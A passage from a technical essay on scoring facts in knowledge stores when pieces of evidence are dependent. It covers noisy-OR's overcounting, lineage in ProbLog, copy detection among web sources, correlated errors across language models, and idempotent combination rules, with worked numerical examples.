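The loop can also run through an extractor's training. Dong and colleagues trained their text extractors by *distant supervision*, in which a program uses triples from an existing knowledge graph to learn how sentences express each relation. They also suggest giving triples with a very low probability back to the extractors as examples of what not to extract. If the store has scored a true triple too low, an extractor might then learn to reject the wording that expresses it. The store would lose later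 supports for that triple, and their absence would count as confirmation of the low score.

When agents pass summaries to one another, the common origin gets harder to see. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* describes how a connection one agent inferred can come back presented as a verified conclusion after several rounds of summarising. It recommends that systems record which fragments of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

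Summaries can also lose the words that show how sure a speaker was. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Both rewrote tentative remarks as flat statements, while a store that kept each remark word for word preserved the hedge. In one test, a conversation mentioned early on that a colleague called Alice was an administrator. Alice later lost that role, but the conversation never said so. In all four sessions, both products stored the claim that Alice had been promoted to administrator, with no sign that it might be out of date. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the entry.

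These are a few constructed sessions, so they don't show how often hedges disappear in ordinary use. Suppose a remark hedged with "I think" deserves a confidence of 0.5, but the extractor receives it without the hedge and assigns 0.9. Two such remarks then combine to 0.99 instead of 0.75. Even if the remarks are independent and noisy-OR is the right rule, the combined score is wrong because the inputs were too high. BeliefMem's minimum starting score has the same effect on doubtful conclusions.

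### Two derivations from one premise

Many stores also derive new facts from the ones they hold, and two derivations may rest on the same premise, as in Zese's example of Kevin's cats. In an invented example, an entry in a parish register refers to Ada Lovelace with probability 0.5 and to another child otherwise. If the entry is hers, the church's location and the family's address each separately show, with probability 0.9, that she was born in London. Each derivation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

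Noisy-OR combines the two derivations into 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.698. That can't be right, because both derivations need the entry to be hers, and the chance of that is only 0.5. The exact answer requires the premise to hold and at least one of the two further steps to work:

0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.495.

With ten such derivations, noisy-OR would give 0.997, while the exact answer would still be just below 0.5.

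Probabilistic databases avoid this mistake by recording a derived fact's *lineage*, the base facts that each of its derivations uses. ProbLog, a programming language whose facts carry probabilities, does the same. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues, 2010) describes the calculation in four stages. The letter *a* stands for the premise, and *b* and *c* for the two further steps.

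1. Give every base fact its own yes-or-no variable, independent of the others.
2. Find all derivations and write each as a list of the base facts it uses. Here that gives (*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*).
3. Rewrite the alternatives so that they can't both be true: (*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c* and not *b*).
4. Add the probabilities: 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.495.

Without the third step, the sum would be 0.90, because the cases in which all three base facts hold would count twice.

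Kimmig and colleagues give an example of a small network in which each link exists with a certain probability. Point d can be reached from point c by a direct link with probability 0.9, or through e by links with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The exact probability that d can be reached from c is 0.94, and noisy-OR gives the same answer because the two routes share no links. The four routes from a to d do share some links, and noisy-OR gives 0.90 when the exact probability is 0.83.

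Exact answers can take a lot of computation. Even a network with a few dozen links can have a million routes between two points, and the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. One early method could handle about ten derivations. ProbLog can handle tens of thousands by using decision diagrams, which branch on one base fact at a time and store repeated parts only once. For larger problems, it computes a lower limit from the derivations it has completed and an upper limit that also includes the unfinished ones.

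Some everyday questions are hard to answer even when the base facts are independent. In *Tractable Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, Niepert and Domingos (2014) give the example of the probability that someone born in 1950 studied under someone who had attended Yale. Their solution restricts which kinds of questions people can ask.

Lineage tracking fully solves the problem of shared premises if the base facts are independent. It does not account for dependence between two base facts that come from the same web page. Like Zese's method, ProbLog counts a fact twice if someone enters it twice. To capture the earlier kinds of dependence, the lineage would have to extend back through the extractors and documents to the evidence roots.

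### A model with one common cause

A small change to noisy-OR shows what a shared cause does to the score. Suppose n supports each have confidence c. With probability s they all share one fate, so that either all of them hold or all of them fail. Otherwise they succeed or fail independently. Then

chance that all fail = s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − c)ⁿ.

The shared fate might depend on a tool that all the extractors use. In this model, s is also the correlation between any two supports' failures, so we can compare it directly with measured correlations. The table gives the chance that all supports fail when c is 0.7.

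| Number of supports | Independent (s = 0) | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

With five supports and s = 0.2, the chance that all fail is 6.2 per cent, about 25 times the figure under independence. Adding more supports of the same kind barely lowers this chance, because they shrink only the second term of the formula. The chance cannot fall below s(1 − c), which is 6 per cent here. Noisy-OR would pass 0.99 at the fourth support, but the correct score never rises above 0.94.

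Adding a sixth support at 0.7 from outside the group, one that fails independently of the other five, cuts the chance that all the supports fail from 6.2 to 1.9 per cent. Adding any number of supports from inside the group instead would leave that chance at 6 per cent.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Many stores now use language models as extractors, but models from different companies may not provide independent supports, because the companies train them on much of the same text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that agents may share, such as a document collection, a tool or an intermediate text written by another model. It also finds that a model adopts another system's error more readily when that wrong answer was already plausible to the model.

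Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used existing results for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and for 71 models on 14,042 questions.

In the first set, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time on average, against 13 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. In the second, they matched 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture, so the problem is unlikely to disappear as models improve.

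This weakens the argument that two extractors would hardly ever arrive at the same wrong birthplace by accident. Suppose two models are each right 70 per cent of the time and, for now, that whether one is wrong on a question is independent of whether the other is. If they give the same answer in 13 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, about 2 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they do so in 42 per cent of those cases, about 7 per cent are wrong.

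Different models' errors aren't independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. This task is fairly close to an extractor's task of deciding whether a sentence supports a fact.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an *effective number*, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the votes at hand. For k voters with an average correlation φ, it is

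k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models with an error correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent expected from independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

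Kohli's data also allow a test of the common-cause model. The average error rate was 32 per cent. With s set to the measured 0.39, the common-cause model predicts that all nine models on the panel would be right on 28 per cent of the items and all wrong on 13 per cent. The actual figures were 29 and 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, the figures would be 3 per cent and practically zero. So the floor is real, but the common-cause model overestimates it, because at least one model was right on most of the items that the panel got wrong.

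Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the effective number was still only 2.67. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, it was 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

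Newer models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 models on 305 four-option questions, answered without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it isn't comparable with Kim's pairwise figures, because two models choosing wrong options at random would already average 67 per cent.

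A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75 per cent, would have reached roughly 98 per cent, so the weaker models' accuracy alone doesn't explain why the vote did worse than the best model. Some of the shared failures came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest ones referred to a document that the models didn't have or to a court ruling from after their training, and many models also made mistakes on questions with a "none of the above" option.

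All these studies compare different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, also looked at what happens when one model answers the same question many times. They used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average.

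The individual deviations were practically uncorrelated, so in that sense the answers were independent. But the average error on each question, which repeating the question does not reduce, accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in errors. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent in the median case. The reduction would have been at least 74 per cent if the answers had also been unbiased on each question. By Kohli's formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, rising to 1.65 if the 30 come from different models.

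Repeated answers to a question are independent if the model's typical error on that question is held fixed, meaning that one answer gives no information about the next. The odds rule, however, holds fixed only whether the fact is true. A store has no information about which facts are difficult for its extractor, so the answers it combines remain strongly dependent.

The size of the effect may not carry over to extraction, because these were small models and estimating a quantity from memory is much harder than reading a birthplace off a page. Fortuna and Bertalanič also stress that the cause can't be determined from correlated errors alone. Similar training text would produce them, but so would misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. The researchers largely ruled out answer-key mistakes, because removing suspect answers made little difference.

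Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, and models from different families 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 open models, using small classifiers, called probes, trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. This is because joint failures depend on the two error rates as well as on the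 correlation (see the identity at the start of this section), so a less similar model helps little if it is also less accurate.

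## The case for modelling the dependence before multiplying

Shared errors don't make multiplication wrong in itself. The probability of seeing two supports together is always the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one. So for any supports, dependent or not,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂|₁ × LR₃|₁,₂ × …

Here LR₂|₁, which we can call the second support's *marginal weight*, is its likelihood ratio for someone who has already seen the first. Suppose the encyclopedia and the museum are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, but there is an even chance that the museum copied its statement from the encyclopedia. If Lovelace was born in London and the encyclopedia reports it, the museum does too with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If she wasn't, and the encyclopedia still reports it, the museum does too with probability 0.5 + 0.5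 × 0.3 = 0.65. The museum's marginal weight is then 0.85/0.65 = 1.31 instead of 2.33. From a prior of 0.5, the two supports give a probability of 0.753, which lies between 0.70 if the museum certainly copied and 0.845 if the supports are independent.

On this view, one should model how a store's supports depend on one another and then multiply as before. The hard part is finding the marginal weights, because there is rarely enough information to tell which sources copied from which or which errors the extractors share.

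### Finding copiers by their mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes a way to detect copying when a store holds only the values. It uses another version of the employer example from the previous section. Source A is right about all five researchers. D and E both copied from C, and E made one error in copying.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
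|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

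A majority vote gets three of the five wrong. But A and B agree only on true values, while C, D and E agree on several false ones. Agreement on a true value is weak evidence of copying, because there is only one true value and two good sources will often both give it. Agreement on a false value is stronger evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong and two independent sources seldom choose the same one.

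Dong and colleagues turn this into a test using three quantities: the chance ε that a source's own value is wrong, the number n of possible wrong values, all equally likely, and the chance c that a copier copies any given value. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is εc + (1 − c)ε²/n, which is far larger when n is large. The same reasoning covers shared true values and disagreements, and Bayes' theorem combines the evidence from all three. The table shows how much each observation multiplies the odds of copying when ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings for the bookstore experiment described below.

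| The two sources give | Formula | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same false value | (cn + ε − cε)/ε | 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

One shared false value is therefore as strong a sign of copying as 33 shared true ones. If the prior probability of copying is 0.2, a single shared false value raises that probability to 0.99.

The factor of 400 depends on the assumption that wrong values are equally likely. But an out-of-date employer or a common misspelling can turn up on many sites that never copied from one another. The paper includes extensions for popular wrong values, which treat a shared mistake as weaker evidence of copying when many other sources make it too.

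### The discounted vote

A copier may still supply some values itself, so Dong and colleagues discount its votes instead of discarding them. They go through the sources that give a value one at a time. Each source's vote counts as the chance that it didn't copy the value from any source already counted, which is the product of

1 − c × (probability that the two sources are dependent)

over those earlier sources. In the employer example, the method first puts the probability of dependence at 0.87 for A and B and 0.99 for each pair among C, D and E. Google then gets 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.87) = 1.30 votes, and Washington gets 1 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 1.25 (1.24 in the paper). Google wins narrowly. With Google as the true value, A and B no longer appear to share a mistake, so their probability of dependence falls to 0.18 and Google's vote rises to 1.85. The method now has four of the five employers right.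 It still assigns Carey to BEA, whose 1.25 votes beat one each for UC Irvine and AT&T.

Correcting that error requires knowing the sources' accuracy. A source with accuracy A gets a vote of ln(nA/(1 − A)), a log-likelihood ratio in which n is the number of possible wrong values. The full method is iterative.

1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. Use the current estimates to calculate the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
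3. Add up the votes for each value, weighting each vote by the source's accuracy and discounting it for copying.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values.
5. Repeat from the second step until the accuracies settle.

In the example, A's estimated accuracy rises from 0.52 after one round to 0.79 after four, when UC Irvine overtakes BEA. After eleven rounds the estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true shares of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Accuracy also helps show who copied from whom. A source is probably the copier if the values it shares with another source are much less accurate than the rest of its values.

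The loop has to allow for copying from the start. Otherwise C, D and E win the first vote, appear accurate as a result, and gain more weight in the next round. In simulations where four fifths of the sources were copiers, methods that weighted votes by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote.

Adding discounted logarithms is equivalent to raising each source's likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which only roughly approximates the marginal weight. Suppose two sources give the same value, each has an accuracy of 0.7 and 100 wrong values to choose from, and there is an even chance that one copied this value from the other. Halving the possible copier's vote gives it a likelihood ratio of √233, or about 15. The exact marginal weight is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.003), or about 1.7, because the sources would almost never agree on a false value without copying.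 Discounted voting can therefore pick the right value but give it too high a probability.

### Copy detection on bookstores and against liars

Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores. The task was to find each book's list of authors, and they checked the results for 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Author lists right |
|---|---|
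| Simple vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Vote discounted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

A hundred books is a small sample, but the combined method also did better on the 143 books where it and the simple vote disagreed. It was right on 119 of them, while the simple vote was right on 15. Being copied often was a poor sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right 58 per cent of the time.

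The paper also compares its method with an earlier one, TruthFinder, which scores a value by the chance that at least one of its providers is right. This is the noisy-OR rule, with a damping factor to allow for dependence. Without credit for similar lists, TruthFinder got 71 per cent of the author lists right, the same as the simple vote. It also estimated the bookstores' average accuracy at 0.91, while a check of 46 of them found 0.54. The combined method estimated 0.61, which is much closer but still too high. Copy detection explains little of this improvement, since the accuracy-weighted vote that ignored copying already gave 0.62. Most of it came from replacing noisy-OR with a rule that also takes into account the sources supporting other values.

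Copy detection protects much better against careless copying than against deliberate liars who know how it works. The researchers simulated 25 honest sources, only five of them independent, and added a ring of liars who all gave the same false value for one item. If the liars copied all their other values from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't get the false value accepted. But if they filled in half of their other values at random, six were enough, because they no longer looked like copiers. Four were enough if the ring's leader was always right about everything else and the others copied only 80 per cent of their values.

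### Correlation among true and false facts

Copy detection discounts agreement, but some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. Pochampally and colleagues handle both with one formula. Their odds rule for independent sources, described earlier, multiplies the prior odds by

μ = product of r/q over the sources that provide the triple × product of (1 − r)/(1 − q) over those that don't,

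where r is a source's recall and q its false positive rate, the chance that it provides a triple given that the triple is false. They calculate q from the precision p, the recall and the prior α as q = α/(1 − α) × (1 − p)/p × r. Counting false triples directly would be misleading, because one bad source that adds ten false triples would make every other source look better.

For dependent sources, joint rates replace the products. The *joint recall* of a group is the chance that every member provides a triple given that it is true, and the *joint precision* is the chance that a triple is true given that every member provides it. In the Obama example, three of the five extractors use similar patterns. Each has a recall of 0.67, so their joint recall would be 0.30 if they were independent, but it is 0.50.

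One of the false triples in that example has Obama "administered by" John G. Roberts, presumably from a sentence about the oath of office. Four of the five extractors produce it, with factors of 4/3, 3/4, 2 and 2, and the fifth contributes a factor of 0.4 because it doesn't. The product is 1.6, so with a prior of 0.5 the independent formula gives the triple a probability of 0.62, which is high enough to accept it.

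The correct calculation compares how often these four extractors, without the fifth, provide a true triple and how often they provide a false one. By the paper's joint rates, the four provide a true triple with probability 0.22 and all five do with probability 0.11, which leaves 0.11 for the four alone. For a false triple, the same subtraction gives 0.22 − 0.037, or about 0.18. The true-to-false ratio is about 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.37 that the triple is true, so the store rejects it.

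Dependence should lower the score in some cases and raise it in others, depending on where it lies. The table applies the paper's scenarios to invented numbers. Three extractors all produce the same triple, and the prior is 0.1. Each extractor finds 60 per cent of true triples and 20 per cent of false ones.

| How the extractors are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
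| Independent | 27 | 0.75 |
| Identical output | 3 | 0.25 |
| Same true triples, separate mistakes | 75 | 0.89 |
| Same mistakes, separate true triples | 1.08 | 0.11 |

If extractors reliably find the same true triples but make unrelated mistakes, their agreement should raise confidence more than agreement between independent extractors would, but it should hardly raise confidence at all if they share their mistakes. A copy detector would discount the agreement in both cases because it can't represent dependence that affects only true triples.

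Negative correlation matters too. Suppose three extractors read different parts of a page and never find the same triple, and each finds 30 per cent of true triples and 10 per cent of false ones. A triple that one of them finds should get a likelihood ratio of 3. The formula that assumes independence gives it 1.8, because it counts the other two extractors' failure to find the triple as evidence against it.

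Pochampally and colleagues tested the method on triples that six extractors took from web sentences, on restaurant locations from seven websites and on a noisier version of the bookstore data. Compared with their formula that assumes independence, modelling the correlations raised the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, by 5.2 per cent on average. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank true triples above false ones, by 10.3 per cent. On the bookstore data, the 2009 copy-detection method had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.82, because it also discounted agreement on true values.

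These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers estimated the joint rates from the same labelled triples they used to measure the results. The seven restaurant websites have 254 separate and joint rates, but only 93 triples were labelled. Still, the correlations they found support treating true and false triples separately. Among the booksellers, the groups correlated on true triples had almost entirely different members from those correlated on false ones.

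### Separating the page from the extractor

Extractors and websites fail in different ways, and a model can use this difference to limit the total weight given to several readings of one page. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which five extractors look for Obama's nationality on eight pages. Four pages give it as USA, two give it as Kenya and two omit it. Because two of the extractors are poor, the output supports USA twelve times and Kenya twelve times. A method that treats each page-extractor pair as a separate source therefore produces a tie.

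Their model first estimates whether each page states a given value, by applying the odds rule to the extractors that did and didn't find the value there. On one of the pages that state no value, two extractors report Kenya, but a reliable extractor that would almost certainly have found it does not. The probability that the page states Kenya is about 0.07. The model then applies the odds rule to the pages. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten wrong values to choose from, each page that states a value contributes a factor of 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. The factors multiply to 15⁴ for USA and 15² for Kenya, which gives USA a probability of 0.995.

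This structure limits how much repeated readings of a page can add. Twenty extractors may make it certain that a page says Kenya, but the page still contributes only a factor of 15. The structure also keeps an extractor's mistakes from counting against the website's reputation.

Dong and colleagues ran the model on 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had taken from more than two billion pages, and used Freebase and checks for impossible values to label some of the triples. Separating the two kinds of error made the probabilities more accurate. The average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth fell from 0.131 for the one-step method to 0.105 for the two-step model, and to 0.090 when the two-step model also merged pages with very few triples into larger sources. But the two-step model didn't rank true triples above false ones any better. The area under the precision-recall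 curve was 0.454 for the one-step method and 0.449 for the two-step model with merging.

The model leaves much of the dependence unmodelled. It treats extractors as independent given what the page says, and pages as independent given the truth. If two extractors use the same tool to match names, the model's confidence in what a page says will be too high. It will also multiply a thousand factors when a thousand pages copy one report, as if each page were independent evidence.

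### The effective number of supports

A cruder approach summarises all the dependence in one correlation coefficient, r. It replaces the n supports with their effective number, which Kohli calculated for the panel of nine language models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Bara traces this formula to survey sampling, where Leslie Kish described the "design effect" in 1965. Twenty people on one street tend to give similar answers, so interviewing them reveals less about a country than interviewing twenty people from different places. From 1981 onwards, Robert Winkler and Robert Clemen developed related methods for combining experts' judgments. In their work, experts who share training, methods or data are partly redundant, and the amount of redundancy is a separate input from each expert's reliability.

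The formula follows from a simple model of measurement. Suppose n reports estimate a quantity, and each contains two errors: a shared one with variance σ², from the document that they all rely on, and a separate one with variance ν², from reading it. Both are normally distributed. Averaging the reports shrinks the separate errors but leaves the shared error as it was, so the variance of the average is

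σ² + ν²/n.

A single report has variance v = σ² + ν², and the correlation between any two reports is the shared fraction of that variance, r = σ²/v. Substituting these gives a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n for the average of n reports. An average of m independent reports has variance v/m, so the two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.33, the value Bara measured for language-model agents reading the same memo, the ceiling of 1/r is about 3 independent reports. The second report adds half an independent report, and the tenth adds less than a twentieth. The agents' reading errors were also correlated, at about 0.72, which raises the total correlation to 0.81 and lowers the ceiling to 1.2.

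To use the formula with the odds rule, a store raises the product of the likelihood ratios to the power 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). Suppose ten reports, each with a symmetric reliability of 0.7, all support a fact with a prior of 0.5.

| Assumption | Effective reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | (7/3)¹⁰ = 4,784 | 0.9998 |
| r = 0.33 | 2.5 | (7/3)^2.5 = 8.4 | 0.89 |
| r = 0.33, unlimited reports | 3.0 | (7/3)^3.0 = 13 | 0.93 |
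| Identical copies | 1 | 7/3 | 0.70 |

The chance of error is about 1 in 5,000 if the pieces of evidence are assumed to be independent, but about 1 in 10 after correcting for their dependence. If a store records which pieces of evidence come from the same document, it can group them by document, apply the discount within each group, and multiply across the groups.

The formula is exact only for normal errors that are all equally correlated. For yes-or-no facts it is an approximation, and can be a poor one, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often ten reports are all wrong together. In the common-cause model from the previous section, all the reports are right or wrong together with probability 0.33 and are otherwise independent, so every pair again has a correlation of 0.33. But ten agreeing reports now give a probability of only 0.72, because perfect agreement suggests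 that the reports were not independent. Suppose instead that some facts are harder than others, so that the reports' error rate varies smoothly from fact to fact (following a beta distribution) with the same average and the same correlation. Ten agreeing reports then give 0.92, and further agreement can bring the probability as close to 1 as we like. The formula's 0.89 is a reasonable middle value, but the store's designers would have to know why its reports are correlated before trusting that value.

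Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit directly for yes-or-no answers from language models. In their model, each answer has a hidden normal score and is wrong when the score falls below a threshold. The scores share a common part, which stands for how hard the question is. However many models answer, the error rate of the best possible combination can't fall below

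Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ),

where a is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.33, at least 18 per cent of the combined answers will be wrong. A correlation of 0.33 between the hidden scores corresponds to only about 0.20 between the errors themselves, so a modest correlation in the errors is enough to produce a substantial floor.

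The same analysis suggests choosing supports for the information they add. The best panel consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent, but if errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions can be more useful than a stronger one. Turkmen and colleagues built panels by adding whichever model contributed the most new information about the right answer. These panels did better than panels of the most accurate models on two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews.

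### What it costs to estimate dependence

A method that compares only pairs of sources still has to compare about 385,000 pairs for the 877 bookstores, and it repeats this in every round. On the bookstore data, a simple vote took 0.2 seconds and the full method took about three minutes. The number of joint rates grows much faster than the number of pairs, because a complete model of n sources needs 2(2ⁿ − 1) of them. Pochampally and colleagues avoided a complete model for the booksellers by dividing them into clusters and treating different clusters as independent. They also developed an approximation that corrects only some of the terms and gave similar results in about half the time.

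Later work has removed most of the computing time needed to detect copying among thousands of sources. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) introduced an index that lists the sources behind each shared value, starting with the values most likely to be false. The program stops comparing two sources once the evidence for or against copying is clear, and in later rounds it recalculates only what has changed. On a set of 3,182 bookstores, the time fell from more than three hours to 8 seconds, or 4 seconds with sampling. On the smaller set of computer science books, the slow and fast methods both got 89 per cent of the author lists right. But web-scale stores have far more sources, and *Knowledge-Based Trust*, published the same year, still called copy detection across billions of web sources an open problem.

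Faster computers don't help with sparse data. Only 2,916 of the 385,000 pairs of bookstores had ten or more books in common, and in the bookstore data that Li and colleagues used, 95.6 per cent of pairs had no item in common. Pairs with nothing in common are harmless, because they never support the same fact. The difficult pairs share two or three items, which is enough for a store to multiply their scores but often too little to tell whether one copies the other. In the Google data, 74 per cent of web addresses contributed fewer than five triples. Merging pages from the same website gives the model more data per source, but requires assuming that those pages are equally reliable.

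Sparse data is much less of a problem for extractors. A store with 16 extractors has only 120 pairs, and each extractor may have processed millions of pages, so the store can estimate the dependence among them fairly well. Most of the false triples that the Google researchers examined also came from extraction.

Circular estimation is harder to escape, because detecting copiers depends on knowing which values are false, which in turn depends on knowing which sources are copiers. Dong and colleagues proved that the version of their method that ignores source accuracy always settles on an answer. The version that includes accuracy may alternate between two answers, in which case they stop it, and it can also settle on the wrong answer. In a simulation with ten independent sources that were wrong 90 per cent of the time and nine copiers of one of them, the method detected the copying. But the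 independent sources rarely agreed, so the copied values still came out slightly ahead. This made the copiers appear accurate, and their values gradually came to dominate. The problem disappeared when the researchers added more independent sources.

Dong and colleagues broke this circularity by using known triples from Freebase to set the starting accuracies, which reduced the squared error of the one-step method from 0.131 to 0.063. Separating extractors from pages without using those triples had reduced it only to 0.105. With the same starting accuracies, the two-step model's error fell to 0.054, and this time it also ranked the triples better than the one-step method, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.693 compared with 0.630. Freebase also supplied many of the evaluation labels, so some of this improvement may reflect the overlap.

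## The case for giving no credit to agreement until independence is shown

Many stores lack the data to estimate how dependent their pieces of evidence are. The cautious view is that if nobody knows how two pieces of evidence for a fact are related, the second shouldn't raise the fact's confidence, because it may be a copy of the first. Agreement should count only once somebody has shown that the two are independent, for instance from a record of where each one came from or by grading the chain of people who passed the claim on.

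### Idempotence

A rule is *idempotent* if combining a piece of evidence with an exact copy of itself changes nothing. For a rule f that combines two confidences, this means f(c, c) = c. Noisy-OR isn't idempotent, because it gives 2c − c², which equals c only if c is 0 or 1. The odds rule isn't idempotent either, because a likelihood ratio equals its own square only if it is 0 or 1.

*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) requires any rule that combines dependent sources to be idempotent. *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* adds that this property matters most in decentralised systems, such as ad hoc wireless networks, where it is not always possible to trace information to its origin.

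*State Estimation* (2026) shows how the standard formula for combining independent estimates fails when the estimates are not independent. The formula adds their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance, so combining an estimate with itself halves its variance without any new measurement. The text also describes two parties who take turns sending each other their current estimate and combining it with their own. If both start with a variance of 1, the precisions run 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. After ten exchanges the stated variance is 1/144, when the correct figure is 1/2 at best.

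Averaging is idempotent, but its result depends on how the evidence is grouped, as Denœux (2007) points out in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*. If a store averages the two Lovelace supports at 0.7 and then averages the result with the forum post at 0.3, it gets 0.5, but it gets 0.6 if it starts with the museum and the forum post. The maximum ignores repeats and gives the same result in any order.

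### Limits that hold under any dependence

Keeping the maximum also has a justification in probability. Whenever the strongest support holds, at least one support holds, so the chance that at least one holds can't be below the largest confidence. Adding up the separate confidences counts every case in which some support holds at least once, so the chance can't exceed their sum, and it can't exceed 1 either:

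max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ chance that at least one holds ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ).

Both limits can occur. The lower limit occurs when one random number between 0 and 1 is drawn for all the supports, and each support holds if the number is below its confidence. The weaker supports then hold only when the strongest does. The upper limit occurs when each support instead holds if the number falls in its own stretch of the range, with a length equal to its confidence, and the stretches overlap only once they have filled the range. Independence is one of the possible arrangements, so noisy-OR always lies within the limits.

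| Supports | Lower limit (maximum) | Noisy-OR | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Lovelace entry (0.7, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.937 | 1 |
| Two at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Five at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

For weak supports, noisy-OR is close to the upper limit, so it isn't much of a compromise. If failures coincide at least as often as they would if they were independent, the upper limit drops to noisy-OR itself. Most of the measurements above found that they do. A store could then report a confidence range of 0.70 to 0.94 for Lovelace's birthplace. The same choice between the maximum and noisy-OR arises in programs that use learned rules to fill gaps in a graph.

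The maximum rule is less safe than it looks because its lower limit applies to the chance that a link holds, not to the probability that a fact is true. Suppose two extractors each produce ten triples, seven of them true. If their true triples are all different but their three false ones are the same, every triple they agree on is false, yet the maximum rule gives those triples a confidence of 0.7.

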